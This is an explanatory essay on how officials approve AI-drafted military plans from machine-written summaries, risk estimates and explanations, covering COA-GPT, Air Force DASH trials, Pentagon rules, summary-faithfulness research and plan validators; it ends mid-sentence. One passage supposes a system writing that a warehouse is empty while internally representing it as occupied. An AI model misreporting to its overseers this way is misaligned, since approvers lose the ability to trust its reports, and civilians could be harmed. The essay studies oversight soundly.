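# AI-written summaries, risk estimates and explanations as the basis for approving automated military plans

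## How a machine-made plan reaches the official who approves it

A military plan normally needs the consent of a commander or a civilian official before anyone carries it out. Several armed forces, most openly those of the United States, now test and field software that drafts such plans. The software can produce more in a minute than a person can read in a day, so the approver, the official whose consent the plan needs, works from a much shorter account, called here the approver's view. It contains a summary, some estimates of risk, a stated rationale, and usually a map and a few figures. Software increasingly writes the approver's view too, and sometimes it is the same software that wrote the plan.

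An official who has read one page about a plan of several thousand tasks has judged the plan only as far as the page represents it, which raises a practical question about consent. Researchers have studied machine-written summaries, risk estimates and explanations mostly in civilian settings. There is less public evidence on military planning, and it comes largely from a handful of American experiments.

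### What a plan contains and how staffs condense it

A plan for a large operation sets out who does what, where, when and with what resources. An American operation order has five main paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal), which may fill only a few pages. Most of its length is in annexes on subjects such as intelligence, fires, air defence, logistics and communications. The annexes hold the target lists, timings, routes and supply schedules, and their entries depend on one another. An airstrike at 04:10 may need a tanker aircraft on station at 03:30, a jammer overhead, and airspace that friendly artillery is not firing through. If someone moves the tanker by an hour, the strike fails, even though the main body of the order is unchanged.

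Military staffs compare courses of action before they write a full order. A course of action is a candidate plan for a military task, usually presented with alternatives and developed only far enough to compare with them. Under the US Army's Military Decision Making Process, the staff analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, wargames each one, and compares the results. The commander picks a course of action, and the staff then writes the full order. Doctrine requires each candidate to be feasible within the available time, space and resources, acceptable in its balance of cost and risk against advantage, suitable for the objective, and clearly different from the others.

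The commander chooses a plan from a briefing that contains a sketch map, a paragraph or two on each course of action, a table scoring them against each other, and the staff's recommendation. Commanders have approved plans from condensed versions for as long as they have had staffs, but the people who prepared those versions could answer questions about them. A logistics officer who thought the fuel was tight was in the room, and the commander could ask about it.

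The American president's nuclear decision handbook condenses a plan far more drastically. The nuclear war plan covers a great many weapons and targets, and a president facing an incoming attack might have only minutes to choose, so a military aide carries a handbook of options in a briefcase. Bill Gulley, a former director of the White House Military Office, described it in his 1980 memoir *Breaking Cover* as 75 loose-leaf pages printed in black and red. The president chooses from the handbook and never reads the plan. But planners prepare the handbook in advance, so other officers have time to check it against the full plan. When software writes a plan and summarizes it a minute later, nobody has had time to make that check.

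### From data to the approver's view

An AI decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes assessments or plans, while a person formally decides. It first merges reports, imagery and sensor feeds into one picture of the situation, then generates candidate plans based on that picture and a stated objective. It may also simulate these plans and rank them. Finally, it presents one or more of them to a person as text, maps and figures. Each stage discards material, and a person who is involved only at the end does not see what the earlier stages left out.

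The best-known American system for the early stages is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project for finding objects in drone video. It puts data from many sources on one display and helps users select targets. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon AI chief's statement that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of the military's data-analysis systems. Consolidation saves work, but it may also remove a check, since an officer with two separate systems could notice when their outputs differed.

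Thunderforge goes further into planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced the project in March 2025 with Scale AI as lead contractor. It is meant to let staffs at the large regional commands, beginning with those for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, draft plans with language models and test them in simulation. A newer programme aims above all for speed. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced AI tools that would "compress the time it takes to turn intelligence into informed options" for commanders, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, noted continuing concern about the governance of such software agents. The Pentagon said that the system would not select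 or strike targets autonomously, so a commander would still choose among the options it found.

An older research prototype shows more about the last stage, where the plan is turned into a description, because its developers published the instructions they gave the model. In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory gave OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo excerpts of doctrine, a mission objective, a description of the terrain and the positions of all forces. The model returned courses of action within seconds, and the user could pick one and ask for changes in ordinary language.

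The same model wrote both the task list and its description. The prompt specifies a single JSON object, a structured text that other software can read, in which every course of action has an overview, a name, and a list that assigns a command to each friendly unit. The overview comes first and language models write from beginning to end, so a model that follows this template explains why its plan will work before it has written any of the plan's tasks. The overview must explain why the course of action is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable. The prompt includes no request for weaknesses, doubtful assumptions or reasons to refuse, so the overview is a case for the plan whether the plan is good or bad.

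The human evaluators saw a map with arrows, the name of the mission and a short account of the strategy. Such an overview may not show mistakes in individual tasks. In the example inside the published prompt, the command for an aviation unit carries the identification number of a mechanised infantry unit, an error that a reader of the overview would not see.

In this design, the evaluator gave final approval before the software simulated the plan and reported casualties. Goecks and Waytowich tested the prototype in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units that had to cross a river and take an objective. They generated five courses of action for each version of the system and simulated each one ten times. The best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score. However, the plans led to more friendly losses than those of the expert or the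 rival AI methods, even after two rounds of human feedback. Goecks and Waytowich suggested that this was because their system gave each unit one command at the start, whereas the others could adjust throughout the battle. An approver would have liked to know about the losses beforehand, and a designer could easily move the simulation before the approval.

COA-GPT ran on preview versions of models that OpenAI has long since replaced. Goecks and Waytowich presented it as research and did not claim that any military unit used it. A plan for 16 units is also short enough to read in full, which becomes difficult as the output grows.

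### What the Air Force measured

The clearest public figures on the speed of machine planning come from US Air Force experiments in 2025 called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Developer teams quickly built planning tools, and the Air Force compared crews using traditional methods with crews or software using the tools. The figures officials now cite come from the two later rounds, both held in Las Vegas.

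In DASH-2, six industry teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software for a task called "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports, quoting Major General Robert Claude, that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The tools were therefore about 400 times faster per plan. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that two of the industry teams each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems within an hour, or some 300 per problem.

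The two accounts differ on the quality of the machines' output. Henley wrote that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", and mentioned one algorithm whose recommendations were 70 per cent valid and would have been more than 90 per cent valid after a single adjustment. Claude told reporters that the machine's courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable", and that the errors were subtle, such as not including the right kind of sensor for the weather. Both assessments can be true if the human plans were equally flawed, but neither account gives the human error rate or identifies who judged validity and by what standard. The accounts also differ on what the machines produced. Claude spoke of detailed courses of action for striking targets, whereas Henley described recommendations on which weapon to use and quoted the colonel in charge, John Ohlund, as looking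 forward to courses of action in the next experiment.

The DASH-3 tasks did require courses of action, and this time the best machine also produced better plans than people did. American, Canadian and British operators worked on problems ranging from airstrikes to protecting a disabled ship adrift at sea. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best system reached 97 per cent. Henley again does not identify the judges. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reported that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither account mentions whether the evaluators knew which plans came from a machine.

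Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The organisers had chosen problems outside the operators' normal training and deliberately put the operators under time pressure. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand and, unlike the computers, people forgot parts of them. The company behind the 97 per cent figure had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts for its software. Generating courses of action is one of the Air Force's 13 steps towards an executable plan, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

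Weather caused the subtle error that Claude chose as his example from DASH-2. The DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, and the organisers added closed airfields and delays by hand. The 97 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the software had stopped making that kind of mistake.

Even if the figure is accurate, three plans in a hundred fail. A system with that error rate and the output of a DASH-2 vendor would generate about 180 bad options an hour among 6,000, and if the errors are subtle, the bad options would look like the rest. Claude concluded that a human must stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to make sure the plans are viable. The human would then have to check plans that the machine generates quickly, and checking is slow and needs more expertise as errors become less obvious. The Air Force measured the speed, quantity and quality of the plans and the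 operators' workload, but the published results of the two experiments don't report whether the text beside a plan matched it.

### What American rules require

If the human is there to judge, one would expect a rule on what the human must see. The main American text is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a January 2023 directive from the Department of Defense, since renamed the Department of War. According to the department's summary, the directive's central demand is that designers build weapons with autonomous functions so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. Anyone who authorises the use of these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand.

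These demands concern weapons, so a planning tool that releases no weapon appears to fall outside them, even if it writes the target list. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observed that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The requirement for an "appropriate" level of judgement has also lacked a clear definition, as Liang (2026) pointed out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. An official who reads one page and one who reads the annexes may therefore both have met it.

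The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum keeps commanders responsible and accountable and calls for systems that people can monitor and correct, but it does not address what an approver should see. The updated directive was due in early September but does not appear to have come out.

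The Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting publication in April 2026 but did not release it. The Straits Times quoted passages that predict a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. It includes new material on reducing harm to civilians, and was approved within weeks of the announcement of an inquiry into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The latest openly available edition dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot check what the new one prescribes, if anything, about what the approving official sees.

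Congress has come closest to addressing the subject. In Liang's account, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 would require systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to keep records of target selection data and logic. Such records would help an investigator afterwards, but would help an official deciding whether to approve a plan only if someone put them on the screen. As Liang describes it, the draft does not specify what a summary must contain. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. In mid-November 2026 Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, as Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported, and the change of control in both chambers had made the bill's future uncertain.

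On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The memorandum covers investment, acquisition and force structure, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

The Pentagon has a stricter rule for AI-written code. Since 8 September 2026, its software developers have had to treat such code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The code must pass the same sort of review and testing as human-written code, a human must approve any change to functions critical for safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used. No public rule appears to treat machine-written plans, or summaries of them, in the same way.

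Softer guidance exists, but its effect has been uneven. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. For a report of October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, questioned ten officials about ten AI projects, including tools for tactical decision-making. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The division that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

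### Reading everything, and three ways a summary can fail

With no rule on what the system must show the approver, a conscientious one might decide to read the whole plan. To see what that would take, suppose a decision-support system drafts a plan for a two-week air and ground operation with 4,000 tasks, 400 of them strikes. Twelve items would change the approver's decision if she knew of them. One is a fuel depot on the target list that stands 150 metres from a field hospital, and another is a convoy whose fuel arrives six hours after it has to leave. The system supplies a one-page summary of about 500 words, or one word for every eight tasks.

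At 30 seconds a task, the approver needs more than 33 hours to read the plan, without sleeping or looking at a map. In that time, software running at the DASH-2 rate would write another 150,000 courses of action, though much smaller ones. Reading only the strikes takes three hours and twenty minutes, and she still misses the convoy. Spot checks are poor at finding rare items. If each of the twelve is in a separate task and she reads 100 tasks at random, she has a 74 per cent chance of seeing none of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing all twelve, she must read all but about 17 of the 4,000 tasks.

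Dividing the 4,000 tasks among twenty officers helps more. Each officer would check 200 tasks in an hour and forty minutes, a delay many operations could accept. But this brings back something like the old staff and loses much of the speed for which the commander bought the software. Officers who check tasks separately can also miss faults that lie in a combination, such as the convoy's departure time and the fuel delivery, which are each unremarkable alone. The 4,000 tasks form almost eight million pairs. The officers must then report their findings to the approver in a summary short enough to read.

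So the official depends on the page. Its quality has three separate aspects, though in everyday speech people tend to use words like "reliable" or "true" for all three.

A summary is *faithful* if it contains only what is in the plan and omits nothing that would change the decision. Suppose the page describes the strike on the fuel depot correctly but doesn't mention the hospital, which is listed in the plan's annex on protected sites. Every sentence on the page is true and matches what the system internally represents as true, so the summary fails only on faithfulness. Someone could find the omission by comparing the page with the plan.

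A summary is *accurate* if it is true of the world, regardless of what the plan states or the system represents. For example, a plan sends a brigade across a northern bridge, and the summary reports this correctly. The bridge collapsed last night, but the system has not received the news and still represents it as standing. The summary is faithful to the plan and honest about what the system represents, but it is inaccurate. Comparing the summary with the plan will not reveal the error, so someone has to check the bridge itself.

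A system is *honest* if its statements match what it internally represents as true. A summary can be dishonest even when it agrees with both the plan and the facts. Suppose the plan lists a warehouse as empty of civilians. The system has meanwhile picked up signs of people inside and internally represents the building as occupied, but it still writes "empty" in the summary. The signs were misleading, and the warehouse is empty. The system has still given the approver a statement that it represented as false, and neither comparing the summary with the plan nor visiting the warehouse would reveal this. Similar signs at another warehouse may be right.

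## What a summary leaves out or changes

An official needs only the plan and the summary to check whether the summary is faithful. Researchers have measured faithfulness for years, but mostly on news stories, scientific papers and other civilian texts, so applying their figures to military plans requires care.

### How a model condenses a long plan

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The invented plan has 4,000 tasks of 40 words each, or 160,000 words, which would fit into the largest windows now available. But a model may use some parts of a very long input better than others, so developers often split the document into pieces. In one common design, the model summarizes each piece separately and then merges the partial summaries, in several rounds if necessary. Researchers have summarized whole books in stages like these. In another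 design, the model reads the pieces in order and rewrites a single running summary after each one.

Splitting a plan makes it harder to find a fault that involves two tasks. Suppose the software cuts the plan into 40 pieces of 100 tasks each. The convoy's departure is in the movement annex and its fuel delivery is in the logistics annex, so the two almost certainly land in different pieces. Each entry looks routine on its own, so the model drops both times before the summaries are merged. Even if the tasks were in random order, the two entries would share a piece only 2.5 per cent of the time.

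Rewriting puts early material at risk instead. An item from the first piece must be kept through 39 rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99 per cent chance of keeping it, the item has about a two in three chance of appearing on the final page.

### Six kinds of error

The table gives an invented military example of each main error.

| Error | Entry in the plan | Line in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | No reserve for the river crossing | "A reserve battalion covers the crossing." |
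| Contradiction | Artillery stops firing before the aircraft arrive | "Artillery fires throughout the air attack." |
| Omission | The fuel depot stands 150 metres from a field hospital | "Aircraft destroy the fuel depot on day three." |
| Lost uncertainty | One unconfirmed report places an air-defence battery at the airfield | "An air-defence battery is at the airfield." |
| Over-general claim | The drones identified vehicles correctly in daylight over open ground | "The drones identify vehicles correctly." |
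| Shifted framing | 16 of the 400 strikes carry a high risk to civilians | "96 per cent of strikes avoid a high risk to civilians." |

A reader who has the plan can find inventions and contradictions by checking each sentence of the summary against it. This check can miss an omission, because no sentence in the summary need be wrong. Lost uncertainty and over-general claims are small omissions within a sentence, which still reads well without a word such as "unconfirmed" or "daylight". A summary can also shift the plan's framing even when every figure is correct. These labels describe only the text, so they don't distinguish a model that left out the hospital to win approval from one that ran out of room.

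### How researchers measure faithfulness

In the most careful method of checking a summary, people break it into single claims and look for each one in the source. For example, "Aircraft destroy the fuel depot on day three" contains at least three claims, about the means, the target and the day. The summary's score is the share of claims the source supports. The method is slow for long documents because the checker has to know the whole source.

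The comparison is faster with an entailment model, a program trained on pairs of texts to decide whether one supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. The software pairs each claim with the passages most likely to bear on it, so it can make mistakes when it picks the wrong passage or when the support for a claim is spread over several places.

A third method checks the summary with a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions, usually called a model judge. The instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026) are typical. The judge receives the source and one sentence of the summary, and may accept the sentence only if the source directly supports every claim in it. When in doubt, it must reject the sentence. Even a judge this strict would accept the sentence about the fuel depot and would not flag the missing hospital, because it checks only sentences that are in the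 summary.

To score omissions, a checker must start from the source. One way is to write questions about the source and see whether a reader could answer them from the summary. *LongSumEval* (2026) does this for long documents. FABLES, a 2024 benchmark for summaries of whole books, had already covered the choice of content as well as faithfulness. Another way to score omissions is to list the source's claims and look for each in the summary. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to draw up the lists. OpenAI's GPT-4o found an average of 22 claims per article, and Google's Gemma-27b found 14. A summary containing 12 claims that appear on both lists would cover just over half of GPT-4o's list and 86 per cent of Gemma's.

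A good summary leaves most things out, so a longer list of omitted facts doesn't show an approver which omissions matter. *Focus On Facts* (2026) reports that a similarity measure's correlation with experts' ratings of factual consistency on 1,600 news summaries fell from an already weak 0.21 to 0.02 after training that rewarded near-complete retention of facts. The measure had probably begun to penalize faithful summaries for omitting facts. An approver can detect an invented claim just by comparing the summary with its source, but to find an important omission she has to judge whether the missing information would change her decision.

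### Overstatement and shifted emphasis

The clearest figures on how summaries change their sources are for over-general claims. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some of them also summarized 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it described a result as true of a whole category of people or things, put a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

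Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When simply asked to summarize them, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o wrote 65 summaries with a broad conclusion, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 wrote 89, DeepSeek wrote 46, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 31, and the older Claude 2 wrote 19. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 conclusions and narrowed three. One abstract reported that a diabetes drug was superior to placebo at two stated doses, over 26 weeks, in young patients. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A summary could likewise call a weapon effective when it had worked in only one trial, in one kind of terrain.

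Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Setting the temperature (the randomness of a model's word choice) to zero cut the odds by 76 per cent. Human experts had summarized the 100 full articles for a digest read by doctors, and their conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the original articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'.

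The rates are weak evidence about a current planning system, because all ten models are now old and verb tense matters less in an order about the future than in a report of an experiment. Newer models may still err in the same direction, however. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, without having tested it, that people who rate answers during training prefer confident and widely applicable ones, and many later models were trained with such ratings.

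Framing is harder to measure, so some researchers use sentiment as a proxy. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the label changed in about 22 per cent of cases. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the published version of the study by Alessa, Somane and colleagues, covered five model families and reported 26 per cent. In the earlier version, complete reversals were rare, and the most common change in the interviews was from negative to neutral, in 9 to 13 per cent of summaries. Some of these changes may be labelling errors. A shift from negative to neutral would still be the wrong direction for an approver,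 because the summary would make a worrying annex seem less serious.

Alessa and colleagues also found that summaries resembled the beginning of the source more than its middle or end, by a clear margin in about 6 per cent of cases. An operation order lists protected sites and supply schedules in annexes after the main body. One countermeasure they tried was to split the text into thirds and give each third about the same share of the summary. A military plan would need different proportions, because a summary that gave vehicle maintenance as much space as strikes would be of little use.

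*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured how often news summaries stressed one side of an event. Human writers did this too, but many of the 27 models it examined did so more often.

### Long documents and military material

Models from early 2026 still trailed human writers on content. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by five of these models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human summaries of the same texts. The texts came from five collections, which included very long documents and European legal texts in 24 languages. Three crowd workers rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. They ranked the human summary higher in 66 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the collection. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness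 and faithfulness, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence.

Someone who has only the summary can judge whether it is coherent but not whether it is faithful to its source. An approver would therefore be relying on coherence, and the best models already write more coherent summaries than people do.

The crowd workers may not have absorbed the longest documents, and stronger models have come out since. Liu and colleagues also had the five models judge the summaries, excluding each model's judgements of its own, and the models preferred the human versions even more often than the crowd workers did. Earlier studies had rated AI summaries more highly. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) cites one in which models summarized news as well as people did, and another with favourable results on American defence acquisition. Liu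 and colleagues attribute part of the difference to method, because readers who give one overall preference tend to mix fluency with content.

Few tests have used military material. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an informal trial in which Microsoft's Copilot summarized a handbook and a mission report. Copilot did well, although its answers in the wider trial changed for no apparent reason. In the autumn of 2024, the Pentagon ran a much larger red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately looked for faults. A non-profit, Humane Intelligence, conducted it, according to Defense One (2025). The Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports that more than 200 clinicians and analysts tested three popular language models for two uses, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical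 advice as a chatbot. The participants recorded over 800 possible biases and vulnerabilities. That total covers both uses and counts problems people set out to find, so it does not give an error rate for summaries.

No public test appears to measure how faithfully a model summarizes a finished operational plan. The closest is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026), which tests an earlier step, mission analysis, in which a staff reads everything about a situation and sets out the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Twenty models were given packets of ten to twelve documents about invented crises and asked for a brief of at most 3,000 words. Planning experts had written 1,257 requirements for the ten scenarios, each either a point that a sound brief should contain or a mistake that it should avoid, and a model judge marked the briefs against them. The briefs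 can be checked for omissions because the experts decided beforehand what mattered, but they had to study each packet to do that.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Overall, the models included 58 per cent of the required points that were stated explicitly in a single document, 49 per cent of those they had to assemble from several documents, and 33 per cent of those they had to infer. About 60 per cent of the failures to make a required point were outright omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent were wrong or unsupported statements. In one brief, Claude Opus 5 cited a table of seven partner governments three times and called them "willing regional partners", a phrase that does not show a planner whose airfields are available.

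The models also left out uncertainty. The requirements included traps, such as an unconfirmed report that a careless writer would state as fact, and the judge found that the models fell for 44 per cent of those in the part of the brief that lists known facts. This figure is less reliable than the ones on omission. In a small sample that four planners also graded, the judge found the most serious kind of mistake in 45 per cent of cases, while a majority of the planners found it in only 9 per cent. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the disagreement on such items to confusing wording, some of which they corrected before the main test. The planners agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

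The benchmark has no human-written briefs, so nobody knows whether a real staff would reach 62 per cent. Most of its authors work for Scale AI, the lead contractor on the Thunderforge planning project. The finding that models fall short on their own does not conflict with the commercial interests of a company that sells planning systems. The packets, the briefs and every verdict are public, so outsiders can check the marking.

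### The Columbia slides

People also obscure important information when they summarize, and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a well-documented case. In January 2003, insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing 82 seconds after launch. While the crew was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater and presented their results on slides. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

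One slide had the heading "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, though the heading sounds like good news about the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. Below it were eleven simple sentences arranged on six levels of importance. The last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The engineers were applying their model to an object 640 times larger than the ones used in the tests it was based on (a later analysis put the figure at 400). Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of information whose analysis the accident board included in its report, proposed the heading "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

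A claim-by-claim check would probably have passed this slide, because it did include the main uncertainty, though in the least prominent place and under a heading that suggested the opposite. The 40-minute briefing to the engineers' evaluation room was then reduced to a three-minute item for the managers in charge of the flight. The board found that key explanations had been lost as the information was passed up, and could see how a senior manager might read the slide without realizing that lives were at risk.

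The slides were only one cause. Managers had already refused a request for images of the damage, and the leader of their meeting was in a hurry to conclude that there was no safety problem. Experts were available, but worried engineers wrote emails that never reached the managers, and safety staff at the meetings were largely silent. The advantage of a human staff over a machine-written page is that people can answer questions, but this helps little if nobody asks them.

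### How many of the twelve items survive

Twelve items in the invented plan would change the approver's decision. At 20 words each, they would take up 240 of the page's 500 words, so they would fit, but the model may not select them all. Suppose it keeps each item with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all twelve reach the page is then 0.95 to the power of 12, or 54 per cent. If the summary is condensed a second time, equally well, the probability falls to 0.95 to the power of 24, or 29 per cent. This could happen when the model merges partial summaries or an officer turns the page into a slide.

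The assumption that items are lost independently is probably wrong, because a merge that drops an annex loses every item in it at once. If nothing is known about how the losses are correlated, the probability that all twelve items survive one layer can be anywhere from 40 per cent, if no two items are ever lost from the same summary, to 95 per cent, if they are always lost together. When losses cluster, more summaries are complete, but the incomplete ones are missing more items.

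Still assuming independence, the model must keep each item with a probability of 99.6 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance of keeping all twelve through one layer. In MA-Bench, models met 57 per cent of the requirements that experts had marked as critically important. Analysing a crisis is harder than condensing a finished plan, so this figure is not an estimate of how well models would condense one, but it suggests that 95 per cent may be optimistic.

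### Fields computed from the plan, and random checks

If the plan holds its tasks as structured data, a designer can have ordinary code produce part of the page instead of the model. The code can count the strikes, measure the area they cover and list every limit that the plan breaches. The top of the page might then read: "Strikes: 400. Targets within 500 metres of a protected site: 7. Convoys that leave before their fuel arrives: 1." The code would find both the hospital and the convoy, the second by comparing each departure with the matching delivery. Checking even the plan's eight million pairs of tasks would take little computing time. The code will produce the same figures every time, and an engineer can test it in advance on plans with known faults.

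Plan validators go further by checking whether a whole plan can work. Researchers in automated planning describe problems in a formal language, PDDL, which specifies what each action requires and what it changes. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, explain that agreeing on what these descriptions mean settled what counts as a valid plan, which made it possible to write an automatic validator, VAL. Such a validator steps through the plan in order of time, checks that each action's conditions hold before applying its effects, and finally checks that the goal has been reached. A plan that sent out a convoy with no fuel would fail at the point where the convoy was due to leave.

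In 2006, VAL gained support for constraints on the course of a plan, such as fuel never dropping below a reserve, according to King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*. Howey, Long and Fox used VAL in developing a system in which people and software plan space operations together (*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*). Validators can contain errors too, so Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) built one and proved mathematically that it follows the formal rules. As far as they knew, it was the first validator with such a proof. It covers only part of PDDL, including object types. With suitable types, such a validator could catch the error in COA-GPT's published example, where a command for an aviation unit carries an infantry unit's number.

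All this depends on the formal description. A validator would approve a route over the collapsed bridge if the data showed it standing. Staffs also write much of an operation order in prose, so somebody would have to translate it, and if a language model does that, the old errors can return. Most importantly, code reports only what a designer thought to include. If nobody wrote a rule about hospitals, the field on protected sites will not appear, and setting the limit at 100 metres instead of 500 removes this hospital from the list. The designer now decides what matters instead of the model, but at least does so in advance and in a form that others can read.

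An officer can check a random sample of any text that code cannot check. Suppose the system condenses each of the 4,000 tasks to one line before it writes the page, and the officer compares some of those lines with the full entries. If 5 per cent of the lines are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong line, because the probability of missing them all is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 per cent. Checking 59 lines at 30 seconds each takes about half an hour. The officer should draw the sample after the system has finished, using a method the system cannot predict.

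Finding no errors in a sample of 59 lines makes it unlikely that 200 or more of the 4,000 lines (5 per cent) are wrong, but if 40 were wrong, the sample would still miss them all more often than not. If only one line is wrong, the chance of catching it is the share of lines that the officer reads, which is 1.5 per cent for 59 lines. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, she must read 3,800 lines, which takes almost 32 hours. Code can compare the times, units and coordinates in all 4,000 lines with the plan in moments, but a person may have to notice that the word "unconfirmed" has been left out.

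## Where the risk figures come from and what they leave out

The approver's page also contains estimates, which for the invented plan of 4,000 tasks might be "Chance of success: 86 per cent. Expected civilian casualties: 12. Risk of escalation: low." An officer can check a delivery time against the plan, but can't check these estimates that way because the plan doesn't contain them. They can come from a simulation, a set of rules and tables, or a language model that simply outputs a probability. Each estimate holds only under certain conditions, which seldom fit on the page.

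### Simulated battles

The software simulates the plan many times, randomly deciding uncertain events such as whether a missile hits or when the enemy notices the river crossing. If the force reaches its objective in 820 of 1,000 runs, the software reports an 82 per cent chance of success, with a margin of about 2.4 points either way for random variation. With few runs, the margin is much wider. Seven successes in ten runs are compatible with a true chance anywhere between 35 and 93 per cent. Goecks and Waytowich simulated each course of action from COA-GPT ten times.

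More runs narrow this margin but do not correct the simulation's assumptions. The most important assumption is usually how the enemy will behave. Suppose the plan succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the enemy defends the river and 40 per cent of the time if it withdraws into the city. A simulation in which the enemy always defends the river will give 90 per cent. If intelligence officers think there is a 60 per cent chance that the enemy will defend the river, the overall chance of success is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40, or 70 per cent. The approver needs this overall figure but may be given the 90 per cent, which is correct only if the enemy defends the river.

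A simulation can estimate the risk of escalation only if someone has written rules for when the opponent escalates, so the figure largely reflects that person's opinion. There are few comparable past crises to check it against.

### The American tables for civilian harm

American forces estimate harm to civilians with a fixed procedure. One version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), is public, but its successor is classified, according to Defense Daily. The basic tools still seem to be in use, since a Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus from August 2026 lists the casualty worksheet and the reference tables.

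The analyst first confirms that someone has positively identified the target, then marks out a hazard area around it. The radius comes from a table and allows for both the weapon's effects and its likely error. If there are no civilian buildings or other protected objects in the area, the estimate is "low" and the work stops. Otherwise, the analyst moves on to the next of five levels, which use finer tables and restrict how the force may attack, for example by requiring the warhead to explode underground. Only the fifth level produces a number of casualties:

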